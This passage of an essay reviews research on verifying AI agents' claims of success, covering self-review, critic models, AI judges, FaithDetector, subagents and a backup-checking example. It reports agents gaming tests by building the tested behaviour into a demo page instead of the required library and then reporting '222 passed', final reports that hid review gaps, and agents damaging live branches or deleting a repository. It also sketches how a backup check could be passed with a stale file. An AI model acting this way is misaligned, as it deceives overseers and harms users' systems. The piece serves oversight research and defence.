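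The second model is little use if it reads only the report, because the report is plausible and consistent. It could flag the lack of evidence, but many accurate reports also lack evidence.

A checking script doesn't read the agent's report, so persuasive wording can't affect it. But somebody has to think of in advance each condition the script should check, and choose which machine to run it on.

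### Asking the agent to look again

Self-review is the easiest check to arrange. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into an agent's work. They tested seven models on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and on repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. They measured how many tasks the agents solved, so their results show whether checking improves the work, but not whether it makes the agents' reports more accurate.

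In eight of the designs, when the agent tried to finish, the harness prompted it to inspect, test or continue its work. On average, these designs raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 6.2. Designs that rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to keep working cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as running the agent with no added check.

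Rechecking can also damage good work. In one task, agents had to set up a server that published different branches of a project. One agent, asked to recheck its work, pushed test content to the live branches and left it there. Another, told at the start to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for a further test and lost the part that deployed new versions. Both failed the task, although the same models had passed without the added instructions. This is another reason to give an agent that checks real infrastructure read-only access.

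A separate critic, a cheaper model that started in a fresh conversation, did better for less money. It could run its own tests on the live system but had no permission to change the work, and it sent its findings back to the agent. The four critic designs produced average gains of 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at no more than 1.25 times the cost of running the agent with no added check.

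In one case, an agent had translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a calculation with a negative result. The new program wrote a minus sign, which the old record format leaves out, and the agent fixed the error.

A critic's approval doesn't prove that the work is done. With the best design, agents solved 64.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 55.1% without added checks, but still failed more than a third. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks of varied difficulty, and agents might do better on routine server work.

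### What impresses an AI judge

An AI judge is a model that reads a record of another agent's work and decides whether the agent succeeded. In June 2026, Advani reported that such judges were poor at recognising false claims of success. Five models judged about 300 customer-service runs under several sets of instructions, and in most cases they saw the full transcript.

The results use AUROC, which here means the chance that a judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best result was 0.64, and giving the judges the expected actions and the grading criteria didn't improve on it.

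Advani argues that judges take confident closing language as a sign of success. Each judge stated whether the task was complete and how confident it was, which Advani converted into a failure score from 0 to 1, so 90% confidence in success became 0.1. Advani then subtracted the average score for runs whose closing message claimed completion from the average for runs whose message admitted failure. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36, depending on the judge. It measures how much more suspicious the judges were of one kind of wording, not how often they were wrong.

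Some difference in scores is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But a good judge would have been equally suspicious of all failed runs, and in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs of failed runs, the judges gave the higher failure score to the one that admitted failing.

A small experiment tested the effect of wording by having a model rewrite the closing messages of failed runs to sound confident, leaving the rest of each transcript unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But wording can't be the whole problem, because removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

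In the AppWorld tasks, the judges saw a list of the agent's actions but no closing message. Advani found that they treated long, complicated sequences as signs of success even if no action had changed anything. This is like assuming that backups work because the agent ran 60 commands. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because every run in this test had failed and a judge that confidently recognised every failure would also have scored about 0.5.

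A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise words and phrases that accompany false success, scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half its alarms were false. It isn't fair to compare this with the 13% Advani gives for the best judge at the same rate. The published figures imply that almost half the runs the judge checked were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the runs could catch at most about a fifth of them.

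The simple program also depended on familiar vocabulary. Its score fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. A company with thousands of similar jobs might train such a program, but a shop owner with a single backup job couldn't.

### Comparing each claim with the transcript

FaithDetector, a tool by Yang and colleagues, checks the individual claims in an agent's report rather than whether the agent succeeded overall. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to pick out the checkable claims and compare each one with the transcript up to that point. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason. The researchers' classification of common errors guides the search. One such error is citing real test results that belong to a different version of the program.

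A second agent checking the shop's report should find the schedule entry that supports the claim about 02:00. It should find no restore command and flag the claim about a restore. For "the complete order database", it would find an exit code of 0 and an upload, and it might object that neither shows the copy is complete.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 ordinary reports, and it achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of problems it catches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, giving both equal weight even though unfaithful claims are rarer.

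The baseline was the same model with the same records and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. It scored 80.42%, about 13 points below FaithDetector. The practical difference is larger, because FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and the baseline caught only 60%. FaithDetector's alarms were also correct more often (91% against 79%). A capable model with the full transcript can therefore miss many false claims if nobody tells it how to look for them.

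In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, which the baseline missed. However, FaithDetector also rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted that claim, since the command normally creates the file.

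The researchers calculated the 93.06% using only claims that the records could settle. FaithDetector also can't check anything the transcript didn't record, such as the number of orders in a copy if no command counted them, or the result of the first 02:00 run.

### More agents, or a more independent one

One agent can miss a problem, and whether several are safer depends on what the extra agents do. Smyth and colleagues showed this in a 1,200-run experiment that required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the rest.

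Subagents improved coverage, but when a review with subagents still missed files, the final report hid or denied the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. About half of these incomplete reviews were explicitly reported as complete.

The rise in misleading reports among the Claude models is hard to interpret, because delegation also changed which runs remained incomplete. Perhaps the subagents finished the easier reviews and left the ones most likely to produce misleading reports. Either way, adding subagents didn't make the final report reliable about gaps in the review. The subagents were assigned parts of the review, and none was assigned to check the main agent's report.

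In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested a verifier working in a fresh context on three small software services with 46 deliberately introduced faults. It caught more of the faults than the tests written by the agent that built the software. Occasionally the verifier's own test was wrong and rejected correct behaviour.

A verifier from a different AI company didn't catch any more mistakes than one using the same model. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests an owner can start with a fresh session of the same model. That session shouldn't see the first agent's explanation, or it may misunderstand the job in the same way.

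In Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, using four critics instead of one raised the share of solved tasks from 62.7% to 65.8%, at 1.33 times the total cost.

### When the agent can run the test

An agent can pass a check of system state without delivering what the user asked for, even though such a check seems safe from persuasive language. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz demonstrated this in *Building to the Test* (June 2026) with two production agents, both versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

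The two agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can call. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The agents could never read the tests' code, but in two of the three conditions they could run the tests and see each one's name and whether it passed. In one of these two, the instructions warned the agents to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the other, the researchers removed the warning. Each agent did the task three times under each condition, for a total of 18 runs.

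Without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, 11 of the 12 runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

The near-perfect scores were misleading because the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 7 of those 11 runs, the agent had put at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the page, and the library's version was missing or unused. For one of these runs, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a library that its demonstration page did use, 12 of the 29 failed.

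The completion reports didn't reveal the problem. One agent reported a reimplemented table with "222 passed", but it had written a single 1,758-line demonstration file and no library.

The GPT version did this in five of its six runs with access, and the Claude version in two of six, both without the warning. With one task and 18 runs, Ma and colleagues can show that the failure happens but not how common it is. The tests were fair, since a correct library would have passed them all, but they couldn't distinguish a working library from a page that behaved like one.

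The same could easily happen with an acceptance script for backups. Suppose the script checks that the storage contains a file less than 24 hours old and larger than 400 MB. An agent trying to clear a failed check could upload last week's file again under a new name. The agent might treat this as a repair, and the check would pass.

Hiding the script's code isn't enough if the agent can run it as often as it likes, because the agents in this experiment never saw the test code either. Sion and April recommend withholding the acceptance checks from the builder and returning only a reproducible example of what failed. The owner could say, "The restored copy has no orders after 11 May 2024," without revealing the other comparisons. The agent still learns something about the test from each answer, so after several rounds of repairs she should add a check the agent hasn't seen.

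Keeping every test secret would be a mistake, though. The agents without access to the tests left out 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours, so the tests clearly helped with the parts they covered. The agent should know all the conditions for "done", but the owner can keep secret which orders she will look up and which machine she will restore them on.

### Does the over-trust move to the checker?

A checker's pass is also automated output, and people may accept it as readily as they accepted the first agent's report that the work was done. They might even trust it more, because it looks like a second opinion.

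The danger depends on how much less carefully the owner checks the work herself. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 jobs have a serious fault and her checks catch 90% of them, so five get through. She then adds an automatic check that catches 80%. If she keeps checking as carefully, and the tool's misses are independent of hers, about one gets through. If she stops looking because the automatic check passed, ten get through, twice as many as before she had the tool. To do no worse than before, she still has to catch half of the faults that the tool misses.

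A checker that shares the agent's blind spots makes over-trust harder to avoid. If the agent wrote both the backup script and the script that checks the backup, and both use the staging database, a passing check makes people more confident without showing whether the production database was backed up.

But an independent check of system state that is easy to run reduces what a person has to examine. A nightly restore test checks the same things she would, more regularly. She can then spend her time on what the script doesn't cover, such as whether it reads the right database and whether she could find the key after losing the server. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that results from AI systems that do scientific research are easier to audit when an outside verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, determines which results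 count.

The evidence for this reply is about how well the checkers perform. Separate critics raised the number of solved tasks, a fresh verifier found more planted faults, and FaithDetector caught most of the unfaithful claims that could be settled from the records. None of these studies measured whether people looked less carefully after a checker passed the work. Yang and colleagues explicitly leave open how their detector would affect users' decisions.

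The evidence for the worry comes from studies of people in other settings. Operators in the flight simulations watched a steadily reliable system less closely, and users of Microsoft's browser agent seemed more confident in wrong answers when the display marked requirements as met. Neither experiment used an independent check of system state. No study in this research has compared the faults that reach production when people work with and without such a check.

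An owner can roughly test her own setup by occasionally running the script on a restored copy with half the orders removed. If the script passes the copy, the script needs repair. If the script rejects it and nobody responds to the alert, the problem is how people use the script.
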